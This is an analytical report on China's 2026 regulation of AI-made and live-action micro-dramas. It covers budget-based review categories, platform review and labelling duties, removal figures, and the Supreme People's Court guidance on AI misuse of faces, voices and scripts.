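Since June 2024, when the same thresholds applied to all micro-dramas, the NRTA has relaxed the limits for live-action productions far more than it has tightened those for AI. The upper live-action threshold has risen from 1 million yuan to 3 million, and the lower one from 300,000 to 1 million. The lower AI threshold is still 300,000 yuan, and the upper one has fallen only from 1 million to 800,000. The 900,000-yuan live-action family drama would therefore have needed provincial review in 2024 but no longer does. The NRTA may have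 raised the live-action limits before its August notice, which it presented as consistent with rules already in force. The higher limits support live-action producers without a subsidy by saving them time and paperwork.

### When AI makes the same show cheaper

The thresholds are stricter for AI shows at the same budget, but the AI version of a show costs less than the live-action version, so it can fall into a lower category. For example, a live-action romance that costs 1.2 million yuan is in Category Two. If AI could make it for a tenth of that, 120,000 yuan, it would fall into Category Three. Provincial officials would then not have to review it, even though the story and potential audience are the same.

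This would happen to every live-action title in Category Two, because a tenth of a budget between 1 million and 3 million yuan is always less than 300,000. A live-action show would have to cost at least 8 million yuan for its AI version to fall into Category One on budget alone.

The thresholds for AI-made shows are about 27% and 30% of those for live-action shows. The AI and live-action versions of a show would therefore be treated roughly alike if the AI version cost a little under a third as much to make. If it cost a tenth as much, the equivalent AI thresholds would be 300,000 and 100,000 yuan.

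The NRTA can change the thresholds by issuing another notice, but lowering the AI threshold to 100,000 yuan would send many premium AI serials to provincial bureaus, which would need far more reviewers. With the threshold at 300,000 yuan, a 100,000-yuan AI serial would have to cost three times as much to leave Category Three. Live-action serials with the budgets common in Zhengzhou are also in Category Three. The gap between the AI and live-action thresholds therefore affects only a small group of unusually expensive AI titles. For the rest, the list of sensitive subjects matters much more.

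### Is budget a good measure of risk?

Two academics defended the categories in Legal Daily, a state newspaper. Yang Ji, of the Communication University of Zhejiang, said the categories let the market and platforms handle ordinary stories while officials concentrate on sensitive subjects and works with wide reach. Zhang Zizhong, a researcher at Zhejiang University, argued that a single standard would be imprecise and might suppress experiments. He said works with more money and influence should bear more responsibility, and small productions should have room to try things.

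Another argument for classifying serials by budget is that officials have to decide who reviews a serial before anyone has watched it, when they know its budget but not how large its audience will be. In film and television, budget used to be a reasonable guide to audience size, because a producer who spent millions needed many viewers to earn the money back.

AI has weakened this link. Zhang himself told Legal Daily a month earlier that AI dramas cost very little and can quickly reach huge audiences, so even a small one can do harm on a large scale. A Yan's series became a hit on about a thirtieth of the budget that would take it out of Category Three.

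Zhang can want lighter review for small productions in general and still worry about cheap AI serials without contradiction. But the thresholds cannot satisfy both positions, because if they are low enough to cover a cheap serial that millions will watch, they also cover thousands of experiments that hardly anyone will see.

The list of sensitive subjects solves part of the problem, since it applies at any budget. But it covers matters that are sensitive for the state, and omits soft pornography and violent revenge, two targets of the summer campaign. Platforms review a 20,000-yuan serial full of either, while the government reviews even a harmless one about a village policeman. Control of vulgar content therefore depends almost entirely on how well the platforms review it.

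Audience size would be a better measure, at least for a second check. Platforms know how many people are watching each serial and could send a title to officials once it passed a certain number of plays. The Measures already require platforms to grade the people who supply and promote micro-dramas similarly, by output, users and traffic. Officials would see a harmful serial only after a large audience had, so this check could supplement review before release but not replace it.

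### Mixed productions and budgets on paper

The August notice defines a live-action micro-drama as one "mainly" performed by real people, and an AI micro-drama as one "mainly" generated by AI. It includes no test for "mainly", which could refer to the share of running time, shots or budget, or to whether real actors play the leading characters.

The two definitions also use different criteria. A serial in which actors play every role in front of generated palaces and mountains arguably fits both, because people do all the acting while AI produces most of the picture. Hand-drawn animation fits neither. A performance in which an actor's movements drive a generated face is also hard to classify.

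For many productions the answer makes no difference. Under 300,000 yuan, an ordinary story is in Category Three either way, and from 3 million it is in Category One either way. Between those figures, the AI label always means a stricter category:

- From 300,000 to under 800,000 yuan, an AI title is in Category Two and a live-action one in Category Three.
- From 800,000 to under 1 million, the AI title is in Category One and the live-action one still in Category Three.
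- From 1 million to under 3 million, the AI title is in Category One and the live-action one in Category Two.

Many mixed productions could plausibly fall within this range because they pay for actors as well as computing. Their producers have a strong incentive to call them live-action. That incentive may serve the regulator's policy if it leads studios to hire actors for work they would otherwise have generated with AI, but it could also lead them to hire just enough actors to qualify.

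A producer near a threshold could also try to report a smaller budget. Neither the Measures nor the August notice defines "investment". The documents a company must submit with a finished Category One serial do not include accounts, although the application form may ask for a figure. Labour is the easiest cost to leave out of an AI serial's budget. A crew of 20 on 5,000 yuan a month costs 300,000 yuan over three months. If their pay counts as investment, it alone puts the serial in Category Two. Otherwise, the serial could stay in Category Three.

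A definition would not be hard to write. Shenzhen's guide for subsidy applicants counts labour, travel, equipment hire, costumes, copyright, insurance and post-production as filming and production costs. It excludes publicity and paid online traffic, and treats script costs separately. Where a subsidy depends on spending, producers are instead tempted to report as much as they can. Officials could compare the two figures for the same serial if the offices that collect them share their records.

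Understating a budget carries some legal risk. A serial that belongs in Category One or Two but has only a platform's programme number lacks the approval it needs, so the regulator could presumably treat its release as unauthorised. But the regulator would first have to show what the serial actually cost, and without a definition of cost, the producer could dispute the figure.

### Calls for finer standards

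In mid-August, before the Measures took effect, Legal Daily reported that some experts wanted separate, more detailed standards for reviewing AI dramas. The report came after Anhui's satellite channel showed *Peach Blossom Pool*, a drama about traditional culture that AI had helped to make at every stage. The paper noted that AI dramas already had to carry labels and follow the national filing and review system, but that the industry was changing too fast for these rules to cover the whole process.

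Wang Jun, a copyright lawyer in Beijing, welcomed the Measures. He said AI dramas had long suffered from vague definitions, inconsistent review standards and unclear responsibilities for platforms, and that the new rules offered a relatively clear solution. He still wanted the industry to write guidelines and ethical standards for AI drama, and to set up a system for recording who owns a digital character and who may use it. He also worried that, because studios produce AI serials in batches, a single stolen design or faulty model could affect a whole series of works.

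Zhang Zizhong made the most practical proposal. He wanted makers to get permission for faces, voices and existing works before production, and to keep a file on each serial recording the sources of its script, music, pictures, characters, models and training material. He also wanted each work to name a producer and a person responsible for its content. Zhang was mainly concerned with people's rights, but the file could also help with classification. If it recorded how the studio made each shot and what it paid, a reviewer could check the "mainly AI" label and the budget.

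The NRTA does not seem to have answered these proposals directly. Its notice of 17 August, issued a few days after the report, settled the budget lines but set no separate standards for judging the content of AI dramas and did not require production files. Both measures would fit naturally in the implementing rules that the agency said in December it wanted to speed up.

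## Human review, AI labels and removals on the platforms

Officials do not see most AI micro-dramas before release, so the control that the NRTA promised in November depends largely on the platforms. The Measures give platforms many duties. The agency has since issued stricter instructions on user-uploaded serials and demanded that people, not just software, review everything.

### What a platform must do

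A platform must hold the right licence to show video and have a chief editor who answers for the quality of all its micro-dramas. The editor must meet the regulator's requirements, and the platform reports the editor's name to the NRTA and the provincial bureau. The platform must also be able to trace who was responsible at each stage, so officials should be able to find out who approved a vulgar serial.

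For Categories One and Two, the platform only has to check the licence or approval document and show the version that officials approved. For Category Three, it does the whole review itself.

A platform's duties continue after release. It must stop showing banned content as soon as it finds any, inspect the people who supply and promote micro-dramas, keep credit ratings for important accounts, and have a way of expelling offenders. If it brings back an old Category Three title, it must review the title again under the new standards. This last duty matters because makers released 430,000 titles in the eight months before the Measures took effect.

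The Measures were looser about amateur work, but on 4 September the NRTA's department for online programmes tightened the rules on user uploads. According to Xinhua, platforms now had to review every micro-drama users uploaded and could no longer carry individuals' homemade serials on sensitive subjects such as the police or the military. Provincial bureaus were to make platforms check the accounts they already hosted.

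The same notice encouraged platforms to try reviewing serials while they were already running. The platform would probably clear and release the first episodes, then check later ones as they arrive, so each episode would still be reviewed before release. This suits producers who can't afford to finish a serial before they know whether anyone will watch it.

It also exposes them to delays. A creator using the pseudonym Youyou released 20 episodes of a first serial in early October, and 30,000 viewers saved it. Time Finance, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in December that the later episodes then waited 14 days for review. Youyou said a serial has a life of about 30 days, and the audience kept shrinking even after new episodes appeared. Other creators told the outlet that reviews of user uploads had slowed noticeably since September.

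### How many reviewers it would take

The Measures require review, but their chapters on review and broadcasting don't require a person to do it. Officials demanded human review in the speech of 5 November and at the meeting of 1 December, but in the published accounts they did not explain whether a person must watch every minute or whether software can check first and pass doubtful scenes to a person. Some platforms already run automatic checks before the formal review.

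On the strictest reading, human review means that a person watches every micro-drama in full. Makers released about 490,000 micro-dramas in the first nine months of 2026, or about 1,800 a day. Suppose the average micro-drama runs for 90 minutes and a reviewer can watch attentively for six hours a day. Watching each one once would then take 2,700 hours a day, the work of 450 people. If reviewers work five days a week, the platforms would need about 630 of them.

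Both suppositions are guesses, and the total is sensitive to them. Each row after the first in this table changes one thing and keeps the rest:

| Assumption | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| One person watches each 90-minute title once | 630 |
| The average title lasts 20 minutes | 140 |
| Two people watch each title | 1,260 |
| Three platforms carry each title, and each reviews it | 1,890 |

The average length is the least certain of these. Premium AI serials often run 100 minutes, but a low-budget one may last only 20. The estimate also leaves out titles the platforms reject, which somebody has to watch at least until the first clear violation.

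Salaries are unlikely to be the obstacle to human review. Caixin puts a graduate's pay in AI drama production at 5,000 yuan a month. At that rate, 1,890 reviewers would cost about 113 million yuan a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the market, and paying one of them to watch a 90-minute serial once would cost less than 60 yuan. Finding hundreds of reviewers who agree on whether a rich hero promotes money worship is harder. The NRTA seems to recognise this, since in December it told platforms to improve their reviewers' professional skills and called for better review standards.

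Makers probably lose more money waiting for review than platforms spend on it. Liu Shuai, a co-founder of a micro-drama company, told Time Finance that teams could no longer survive by making a hundred serials and living off one hit. Xu Bin, a senior vice president of the web-novel company Zongheng, expected stricter review to raise costs, lengthen schedules and put professional studios back in the lead. He thought this would be good for quality, though Zongheng would also benefit because it sells stories to those studios.

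Platforms do not seem to publish how many reviewers they employ, so outsiders cannot check whether they have enough. The closest evidence is the number of serials they release. Time Finance counted about 500 new AI titles and 18 live-action ones on Hongguo on 2 December. According to DataEye, Hongguo had averaged about 2,000 new comic dramas a day in the first quarter. An unconfirmed rumour said Hongguo had limited its reviews to 500 titles a day. On the assumptions above, reviewing that many would occupy 125 reviewers.

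A shortage of reviewers is only one possible explanation for the fall. The count covers a single day, right after the NRTA had told platforms to cut back on popular themes, and makers may have held serials back to see what would pass. Studios were also shrinking for their own reasons. Several employees of the micro-drama producer Jiuzhou Culture told Time Finance that it was laying off many people, including in its AI generation department. The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because DataEye's count of 2,000 a day for Hongguo alone is higher than the under 1,400 a day implied by the netcasting association's count for the whole country in the same quarter.

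### The AI notice and the moss flower

Article 34 of the Measures requires every episode of an AI-made micro-drama to carry a notice in a prominent place. It refers makers and platforms to existing state rules for the details. Beijing Youth Daily linked Article 34 to the national measures on labelling AI-generated content, which have been in force since September 2025.

Those rules require a visible mark and a software-readable one embedded in the file's metadata. On a video, the visible mark has to appear on the opening frame and near the player. The embedded mark records that AI generated the content, which service did so, and a reference number. A platform that finds the embedded mark must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If there is no mark, the platform labels the video as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares the use of AI, and as suspected of being AI-generated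 when the platform's own software detects signs of AI.

Micro-dramas are a difficult case for this system. A maker joins hundreds of clips and exports them as a new file, and the metadata may not survive the editing. The labelling rules forbid people to remove marks maliciously, but editing can also remove them by accident. The platform then has to rely on the maker's honesty or on its own detection software, and photorealistic serials are made to look filmed. Some makers also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because the budget thresholds are stricter for AI titles.

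A second label, the unified micro-drama label, came in with the Measures on 1 September. It shows a moss flower, a reference to a line by the Qing dynasty poet Yuan Mei about moss flowers that are as small as grains of rice but still bloom like peonies. According to the technology site IT Home, a red and gold version appears for three seconds at the start of Category One serials, and a small flower then stays in the top right corner of every episode. Films, television dramas and web series already had their own labels.

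The moss flower label shows that a serial has entered the official system. Live-action, AI and interactive serials each have their own version, Xinhua reported, and the AI version includes a letter A that resembles the Chinese character for "person". Makers add the label before they submit a serial, and platforms check it. Nobody may crop or recolour the label, or invent a licence number to go with it.

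The AI version of the flower may also satisfy the requirement for a visible notice, but not the one for an embedded mark. The two systems can also treat the same serial differently. The NRTA classifies a serial as AI-made only if AI "mainly" generated it, while Article 34 covers micro-dramas generated or produced using AI, without that qualifier. A serial with human actors and AI-generated palaces could therefore carry the live-action flower and still need an AI notice. Both labels would be correct, but together they might confuse viewers.

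Xinhua reported that platforms had until the end of October to put the new label on all Category Three titles, while IT Home reported that the deadline applied to all new releases. Most new releases are probably in Category Three, so the reports differ mainly on whether older serials needed the label. Neither the NRTA nor the platforms seem to have announced whether the platforms met the deadline.

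### What the apps may recommend

Platforms must regularly test their recommendation algorithms, including the data they use and the results they produce. Article 37 requires platforms to recommend good micro-dramas first and forbids models that lead users into addiction or overspending.

It defines none of these terms. Almost any system that learns to keep people watching, or even a cliffhanger every two minutes, could count as encouraging addiction. "Good" can also be read in different ways. A platform could take the regulator's statement that live-action dramas are the mainstay of quality work as a reason to rank them higher, or it could promote a popular AI serial as good.

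People's Daily reported that at the December meeting the NRTA credited the main platforms with stopping payments to viewers for watching, and with adding reminders to rest and a "time lock". The NRTA also set a year-end deadline for abolishing the payments, so some platforms were evidently still making them.

Under the order to cut back on formulaic stories, platforms must limit how many such serials appear in their charts. They may not deliberately favour these serials in search results or use themes such as rebirth as menu categories. Makers soon described the order in chat groups as a ban. The head of Tinghuadao, a micro-drama label, told Time Finance that it only required a reduction in such stories and that the themes remained legal.

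The difference may not matter much to a small maker, because most of a small serial's views come from recommendations. The Tinghuadao executive also blamed the platforms for the repetition. When a serial about an adorable pet succeeds, the executive said, the algorithm promotes other pet serials more, so copying a hit is the safest way to find an audience. If that is right, changing the algorithm could do more for variety than removing copies afterwards. Fu Mingdong, deputy head of the NRTA's research academy, similarly said in November that recommendation algorithms should not optimise for clicks alone, according to Xinhua.

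### The June campaign

Before the Measures existed, the NRTA relied on its summer campaign. According to the agency's announcement, the campaign began on 1 June and was to last two months. Its targets included money worship, content harmful to children, distorted ideas of love and marriage, "feudal dregs" (roughly, superstition and backward customs) and vulgar titles.

*China targets micro-dramas in nationwide content crackdown* (2026), in the Thai newspaper The Nation, linked the attack on displays of wealth to President Xi Jinping's "common prosperity" programme to narrow the gap between rich and poor. It also reported that WeChat and Douyin had already begun removing serials when the campaign was announced.

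Platforms publish some figures on the works they block or remove. Hongguo blocked or removed 205 micro-dramas in February, while Kuaishou blocked, corrected or removed more than 700 works in July, according to Beijing Youth Daily. WeChat reported in an August notice that it had removed several dozen. In July, Hongguo blocked or removed 12,347 AI serials, according to National Business Daily's *红果短剧：7月累计拦截下架12347部AI剧* (2026). Reviewers stopped most of these before release, and 82 of the AI serials blocked that month had harmful plots involving children.

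Hongguo's total in July was 60 times its total in February. Submissions grew enormously between those months, and the campaign gave the company a reason to look harder and to publicize the results. Without the number of serials Hongguo reviewed, nobody can tell whether makers were behaving worse or the company was rejecting a larger share. The lack of review figures also makes it impossible to tell whether Hongguo is stricter than Kuaishou or receives more serials.

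Hongguo also raised its technical standards from 21 July, requiring smoother cuts, more natural changes of expression and better matching of sound and picture, Beijing News reported. The standards applied to photorealistic AI dramas in genres such as urban romance and family stories, where AI dramas compete most directly with actors. Two days later the company told makers to stop giving characters in different serials nearly identical faces, and announced a clean-up of these "high-frequency AI faces". Software that compares faces is better placed to catch this repetition than a reviewer who sees only one serial at a time.

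### What the removal figures can show

At the press conference on 17 September, Wang Xiaoliang of the NRTA said that since the start of the year authorities had removed 68,000 micro-dramas and directed platforms to act against more than 1,200 accounts (Cui Can, 2026, *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom*). More than 90% of the content involved was AI-made.

That does not show that AI dramas break the rules more often, because Wang also said that more than 90% of the year's new titles were AI-made. If officials had removed serials at random, more than 90% of those removed would also have been AI-made.

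"More than 90%" is also too vague to show whether AI serials were more likely to be removed than live-action ones. Wang's statement would be true if AI made 91% of the new titles and 99% of the removed ones, in which case an AI serial would be about ten times as likely to be removed as a live-action one. It would also be true if those percentages were reversed, and an AI serial would then be about a tenth as likely to be removed.

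Comparing removal rates also depends on the disputed release counts. The netcasting association's figures put AI's share of new titles at 75% in the first half of the year. If that share were correct for the whole period, AI serials would have been at least three times as likely to be removed as live-action ones. The NRTA could settle the question by publishing how many AI and live-action titles were released and how many of each it removed.

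Even a higher rate would not prove that AI makes worse dramas. Live-action serials cost more, so their makers risk more money and probably take more care. Inspectors may also check AI titles more closely because the regulator keeps warning about them.

Later totals are larger and harder to interpret. According to People's Daily, the NRTA reported on 1 December that it had removed 195,000 harmful or vulgar micro-dramas since the start of the year, along with 280,000 formulaic works and 42,000 items with stolen faces or voices. Another 44 million viewer comments were deleted. The courts have since given guidance on stolen faces and voices.

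The September figure of 68,000 counted titles, but the December figure of 195,000 used *buci*, a Chinese unit that counts instances, so a serial removed from three apps probably counts three times. The increase therefore does not mean that removals nearly tripled in ten weeks. The harmful and formulaic totals add up to 475,000. If each were a different serial, that would be a surprisingly large share of the nearly 550,000 titles released by the end of October. The verb used for the formulaic works, "clear up", may also cover serials that platforms only removed from charts or recommendations.

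Time Finance reports that the two-month summer campaign removed 75,000 micro-dramas, which conflicts with Wang's lower total for the whole year up to mid-September. One of the two figures may count instances, or the outlet may have attached a later total to the campaign.

### Refused serials and second attempts

The Measures bar a company from taking a refused serial to another broadcasting authority, but they have no similar ban on taking it to another platform. If Hongguo turns down a Category Three romance, its maker can offer it to Kuaishou the next day. Platforms must report the programme numbers of the titles they accept, but the Measures do not expressly require them to report refusals, so Kuaishou may not know that Hongguo refused the serial.

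Hongguo's July notice invited makers of substandard photorealistic dramas to improve them and upload them again. But a maker can also disguise a serial that broke the rules, for example by renaming its hero, and upload that. Improved and disguised serials both arrive as new files. A shared record of refused and removed serials, with the reasons, would help reviewers tell them apart. The online system for programme numbers would be an obvious place to keep this record.

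Platforms can also apply the same rule differently, and a stricter platform risks losing serials to its rivals. The NRTA has responded mainly by holding platforms responsible for what they show. In December it also promised to revise the review standards, told platforms to keep reviewing children's micro-dramas at a higher level than others, and ordered a check of every platform's licence and internal rules.

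For the rest of the campaign, anyone can report a serial through the NRTA's website, and panels of viewers, experts and journalists are to judge how well each platform has cleaned up, Xinhua reported. On 2 December, a Hongguo user found that a serial they were following, about a romance between a woman and her brother-in-law, had disappeared, along with 12 of the 30 titles on the user's list of upcoming serials.

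## The Supreme People's Court guidance on faces and voices

Some AI dramas use people's faces or voices without their consent. *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, an AI costume drama on Hongguo, had an overweight, vulgar villain. Shen reports in *After a flood of AI-generated dramas* that a stylist and influencer who works with Hanfu, traditional Chinese dress, accused the drama's makers of creating the character from her photographs without permission. A model later made a similar complaint, and the dispute spread quickly on Chinese social media.

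Hongguo removed the series and suspended the studio for 15 days, saying the producer had failed to prove that it had permission for its source material. Hongguo therefore did not have to decide whether the villain was a copy of the stylist. The company later said it had reviewed about 15,000 AI productions and acted against hundreds of them. Shen does not mention a lawsuit or any payment to either woman.

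Famous actors have the same problem. *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that Song Weilong, Yang Zi, Xiao Zhan and Dilraba Dilmurat have repeatedly issued statements about the use of their images in AI micro-dramas. Some makers blend or imitate famous faces, presumably so that fans will recognise the star but lawyers will be unable to prove whose face was used.

### The law behind the guidance

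On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, published 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance creates no new law but tells judges how to apply existing laws. *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, suggests that the court chose guidance over a formal judicial interpretation, which carries more legal force, because interpretations are meant to last and take a long time to draft. The drafters consulted local courts, government departments, companies and scholars, but not the public.

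The rights come from the Civil Code, in force since 2021. It defines a portrait as an external image that can identify a particular person, so the right can cover more than the face. Nobody may make, use or publish a person's portrait without consent, or forge one with information technology, with exceptions for purposes such as news reporting and teaching. The Code gives the voice similar protection and treats reputation as a separate right.

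Article 4 of the guidance applies these rights to generative AI. Under the court's published text, a person has a claim over a generated likeness if:

- someone used AI to process that person's name, likeness or similar features;
- the person had not consented, and no law allowed the use anyway;
- the result was a digital figure in which the person can be identified; and
- someone used and published the figure.

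The rule on voices is slightly different. The maker must have trained software on the person's voice and imitated its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation, and the person must be identifiable from the result. Article 4 does not mention publication for voices, so a studio might infringe before it releases an episode, but training alone is not enough for this claim.

The wording on training does not cover a studio that hires an impressionist to imitate a star and then clones the impressionist's voice, because the star's voice never goes into the software. The star would probably have to rely directly on the Civil Code, which protects a voice no matter how someone copies it.

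If a character recognisable as a real person behaves improperly or makes false statements that lower that person's standing, the person can also claim for damage to reputation. The stylist might have argued this, though the studio would have replied that viewers knew the villain was fictional. Close relatives can sue over unauthorised digital versions of the dead. People's Court Daily reported that the drafters added this protection at the request of the court's judicial committee.

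### Does "identifiable" equal "infringement"?

Wu Xiaolin, a Beijing lawyer, told Chen that the court had for the first time explicitly made "identifiable equals infringement" a core standard for AI-generated short dramas. The phrase is a useful warning to studios, but Article 4 is narrower. A studio that has licensed an actor's face does not infringe his rights by using it, even though he is identifiable. Infringement also requires that someone processed the person's likeness, and the law allows exceptions.

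Wu also makes the standard sound newer than it is. Article 4 does not mention dramas, and the Civil Code already made identifiability part of the definition of a portrait. The guidance still helps victims because it directs judges nationwide to apply that definition to generated faces.

The court did not define "identifiable" in Article 4 or say who has to recognise the person. *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test* (Bhatia, 2026), published on the website of a company that works on deepfake detection, takes the test to be recognition by an ordinary person. That is a reasonable guess, but earlier case law suggests a less demanding test. In the country's first case about an AI-generated voice, decided in 2024, the Beijing Internet Court accepted recognition by the general public or by the public in the relevant field, so a narrator known only to audiobook listeners can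 win.

Chinese courts usually look at all the circumstances when deciding whether a person is identifiable from a portrait. Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this leaves too much to each judge's discretion and makes the result hard to predict. He argues that a portrait right protects a person's dignity, identity and property, and that the test should vary with the interest at stake. If a micro-drama humiliated a woman, it might then be enough that her colleagues and family recognised her, but if she claimed lost advertising income, she might have to show that a wider public would recognise her.

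### What counts as consent

The guidance does not specify what form consent must take, but the 2024 voice case partly clarifies this. Yin, a voice-over artist, sued five companies after finding her voice in online audiobooks she had not recorded, according to China Daily's *SPC upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (2025). She had earlier made recordings for one of them, a cultural media company. That company gave the recordings to a software company, which used them to build a product that read text aloud in her voice.

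The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not entitle it to let anyone clone her voice. It ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan. The other three, which had sold or used the product without fault, owed no damages. The Supreme People's Court later named this a "typical case", which signals to lower courts that they should decide similar cases the same way, as National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) explains.

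By the same reasoning, a studio that owns old footage of an actor would still need specific permission to generate new scenes with his face. The Civil Code also requires courts to resolve doubts about a portrait licence in favour of the person portrayed, so a vague clause is risky for the studio.

Posting a photograph online is not consent to appear in a drama. Article 6 of the guidance generally allows developers to train models on lawfully public personal information, within reasonable limits, if the person has not clearly refused, but that article is about training. A studio that feeds a stylist's photographs into a trained model to generate a recognisable villain still needs her consent under Article 4.

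### Producer, toolmaker and platform

The studio that generated and released the serial is the obvious defendant. Article 3 makes ordinary fault the general rule, so a victim seeking damages normally has to show that the studio acted deliberately or carelessly. A studio that uploaded her photographs as reference pictures would find it hard to deny fault.

The company that runs the video model faces less legal risk. Under Article 7, it becomes liable if someone notifies it that its service is generating infringing content and it does not act in time. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity. A user who deliberately prompted the model to produce the content is also liable.

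Victims may not know which company to notify, because a studio's editing can remove the embedded label that records which service made the video.

Article 7 concerns services that generate content, so an app that only streams a serial comes under the Civil Code's older rule on online platforms. The app must also act after a proper notice, and it is liable if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing. The new review duties could make it easier to prove that a platform knew or should have known, because it has to review every Category Three title before release. A famous actor could argue that its reviewers should have recognised him, though the stylist could not expect them to know her face.

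ByteDance owns both Hongguo and Seedance. Someone who finds her face in a serial made with Seedance and shown on Hongguo might have to send ByteDance two notices, one to stop the streaming and one to stop the model from producing more videos with her face.

Article 8 offers a faster remedy through injunctions. The court's research office gave the example of a person whose face is used in AI-made sexual rumours. If waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, the victim can ask for an injunction, and a court can order the user, the platform and the AI service to act, China Youth Daily reported.

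A micro-drama may attract most of its viewers within a month, so an ordinary lawsuit could end long after the studio has collected its money. An injunction could stop the serial sooner, but not every copied face would justify one. If an actor's likeness is used for a pleasant, harmless hero, a judge may think that damages can compensate the actor later.

### Three test cases

Article 4 very probably applies if a studio generates a hero whom viewers recognise as a famous actor, even if it has narrowed the hero's jaw and given him another name. In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court held that an unauthorised AI face swap was unlawful even though the image had been modified, according to a report by the news site Rest of World that Bhatia cites. Viewer comments naming the actor would help prove recognition, and advertisements hinting at him would help prove intent.

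The studio's best remaining defence would be that it never used his name or photographs and that the model produced the resemblance by itself. The prompts and reference pictures could settle the matter, but the studio holds them.

If the studio blends the faces of three actresses, each has to show that she is identifiable in the result. Two of them can sue if viewers recognise both. If viewers recognise none of them, the likeness claims should fail, even though the studio used their photographs without permission.

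The actresses might still have a claim over their personal information. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a face-swapping app that had used a woman's videos as templates and replaced her face with its users' faces. The court found that the company had not infringed her portrait right, because people could no longer identify her in the results, but that it was liable for processing her personal information without consent.

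The hardest case is an accidental resemblance. Suppose an AI-generated shop assistant looks exactly like a teacher in Chengdu whom the studio has never heard of. All her pupils recognise her, so she is identifiable, at least to them. But if the studio used no picture of her, it did not process her likeness in the ordinary sense and was not at fault. Her claim should fail, so Wu's slogan would be wrong here.

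Such accidents must be fairly common. If each of the roughly 441,000 AI titles from the first nine months of 2026 had five main characters, studios would have generated about 2.2 million faces, in a country of 1.4 billion people. Many of these faces are nearly identical, which reduces the number of people they could resemble but makes things worse for those they do resemble.

The teacher's photograph could also have been among the millions of pictures used to train the model. Article 4 does not make clear whether training on it would count as processing her likeness to generate the shop assistant. The lenient rule on training data suggests that it would not, but a court could decide otherwise if the model had reproduced her photograph almost exactly.

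Her case may be stronger after she complains. The studio then knows about the resemblance, and changing a generated face is much easier than reshooting scenes with a new actor. If the studio keeps releasing episodes with her face, a judge might be less willing to call the likeness innocent.

### Rewritten scripts and unauthorised remakes

Copyright protects a work rather than a person. Writers in China call disguised copying *xigao*, or "washing a manuscript". A language model can do it in minutes, replacing every line of dialogue while keeping the plot.

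Under Article 12 of the guidance, defendants cannot escape liability simply because AI generated the copy. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that users infringe if they knew or should have known of an earlier work, generated something substantially similar, and have no defense such as fair use. People's Court Daily reported that judges should divide liability among developers, providers and users by considering the type of service, the source of the training data, and each party's role, precautions and profits.

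A copyright owner who sues the developer of an AI tool must offer initial evidence that the tool generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. If the developer denies infringement, it must provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. Li said this was because outsiders cannot obtain that evidence. Such evidence should matter less in a claim against a studio, where the owner can focus on the two scripts and on whether the studio knew the original.

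Similarity is often hard to prove, because copyright protects how a writer develops a story but not the general idea. Chinese courts do protect detailed plots. In 2014 a Beijing court ordered the screenwriter Yu Zheng and several companies to pay the novelist Qiong Yao 5 million yuan for a television drama that had copied her plot, characters and relationships. A washed script that keeps the same chain of events could also infringe.

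Nobody owns the story of an heiress who is reborn and takes revenge on her husband, which hundreds of micro-dramas use. A copyright owner who sues has to show that the defendant copied particular scenes, in a particular order, that other serials do not share. The formulaic plots that the NRTA wants to reduce therefore make plagiarism harder to prove.

An unauthorised remake is usually easier to recognise. If a studio uses AI to recreate a live-action serial scene by scene, the original producer can compare the two versions directly. If the studio has also copied the original cast's faces, the actors have their own claims, regardless of who owns the serial.

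The court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. Li said opinions had differed widely. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) had already listed both questions among the leading issues in Chinese litigation.

The question about AI-generated content matters to AI micro-drama makers because others may copy their work. In one of the Beijing Internet Court's published cases, a man used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman. Someone else cut off his watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. The court decided that the picture was protected by copyright because the man had chosen the prompts and settings and made his own aesthetic judgements. It awarded him 500 yuan.

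A studio could make the same argument about its serial, especially if it has kept its prompts and drafts. But that ruling does not bind other courts, as China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* notes about the court's cases in general. A script written by a person has a stronger claim to copyright than the generated pictures.

### Checking permission before release

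Ten days after the court published its guidance, Wang Xiaoliang of the NRTA said platforms would have to verify that creators had permission to use a person's likeness or voice, according to *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom*. This check could protect people earlier than a lawsuit would, by stopping a serial before anyone sees it.

It also changes who has to produce the evidence. In court, the stylist would normally have to prove that the studio had used her likeness. Hongguo instead expected the studio to prove that it had permission for its material, and removed the series when the studio could not. Hongguo acted only after a public complaint, but it could ask every studio for the same proof before release.

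A platform can readily check permission when a studio has licensed a real actor's face, because there is a contract. A reviewer still has to confirm that the contract names the person on screen and covers this serial. An invented face has no contract, so the platform could ask for a declaration that the character is fictional, along with the prompts and reference pictures. A dishonest studio could still leave out the photograph it had copied.

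Software can compare generated characters with pictures of well-known actors. Doing this for the whole population would require a platform to have pictures of everyone, which would create a far larger privacy problem than the one it solved. Ordinary people will therefore still depend on a friend or follower noticing a resemblance after release.

The production file that Zhang Zizhong proposed in August would help honest studios here. If the studio in the Chengdu example had recorded how it designed the shop assistant, it could show the platform and a judge that it had never used the teacher's photograph.

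### Proof and damages

The most common objection to relying on the courts is that infringement is hard to prove. Chen reported that blended faces and subtly altered voices make it hard to identify, and that the number of serials in circulation makes it hard to collect evidence. The court's drafters knew of these problems, and People's Court Daily listed the difficulty of gathering evidence, the lack of complaint channels and the high cost of lawsuits as reasons for the rule on injunctions.

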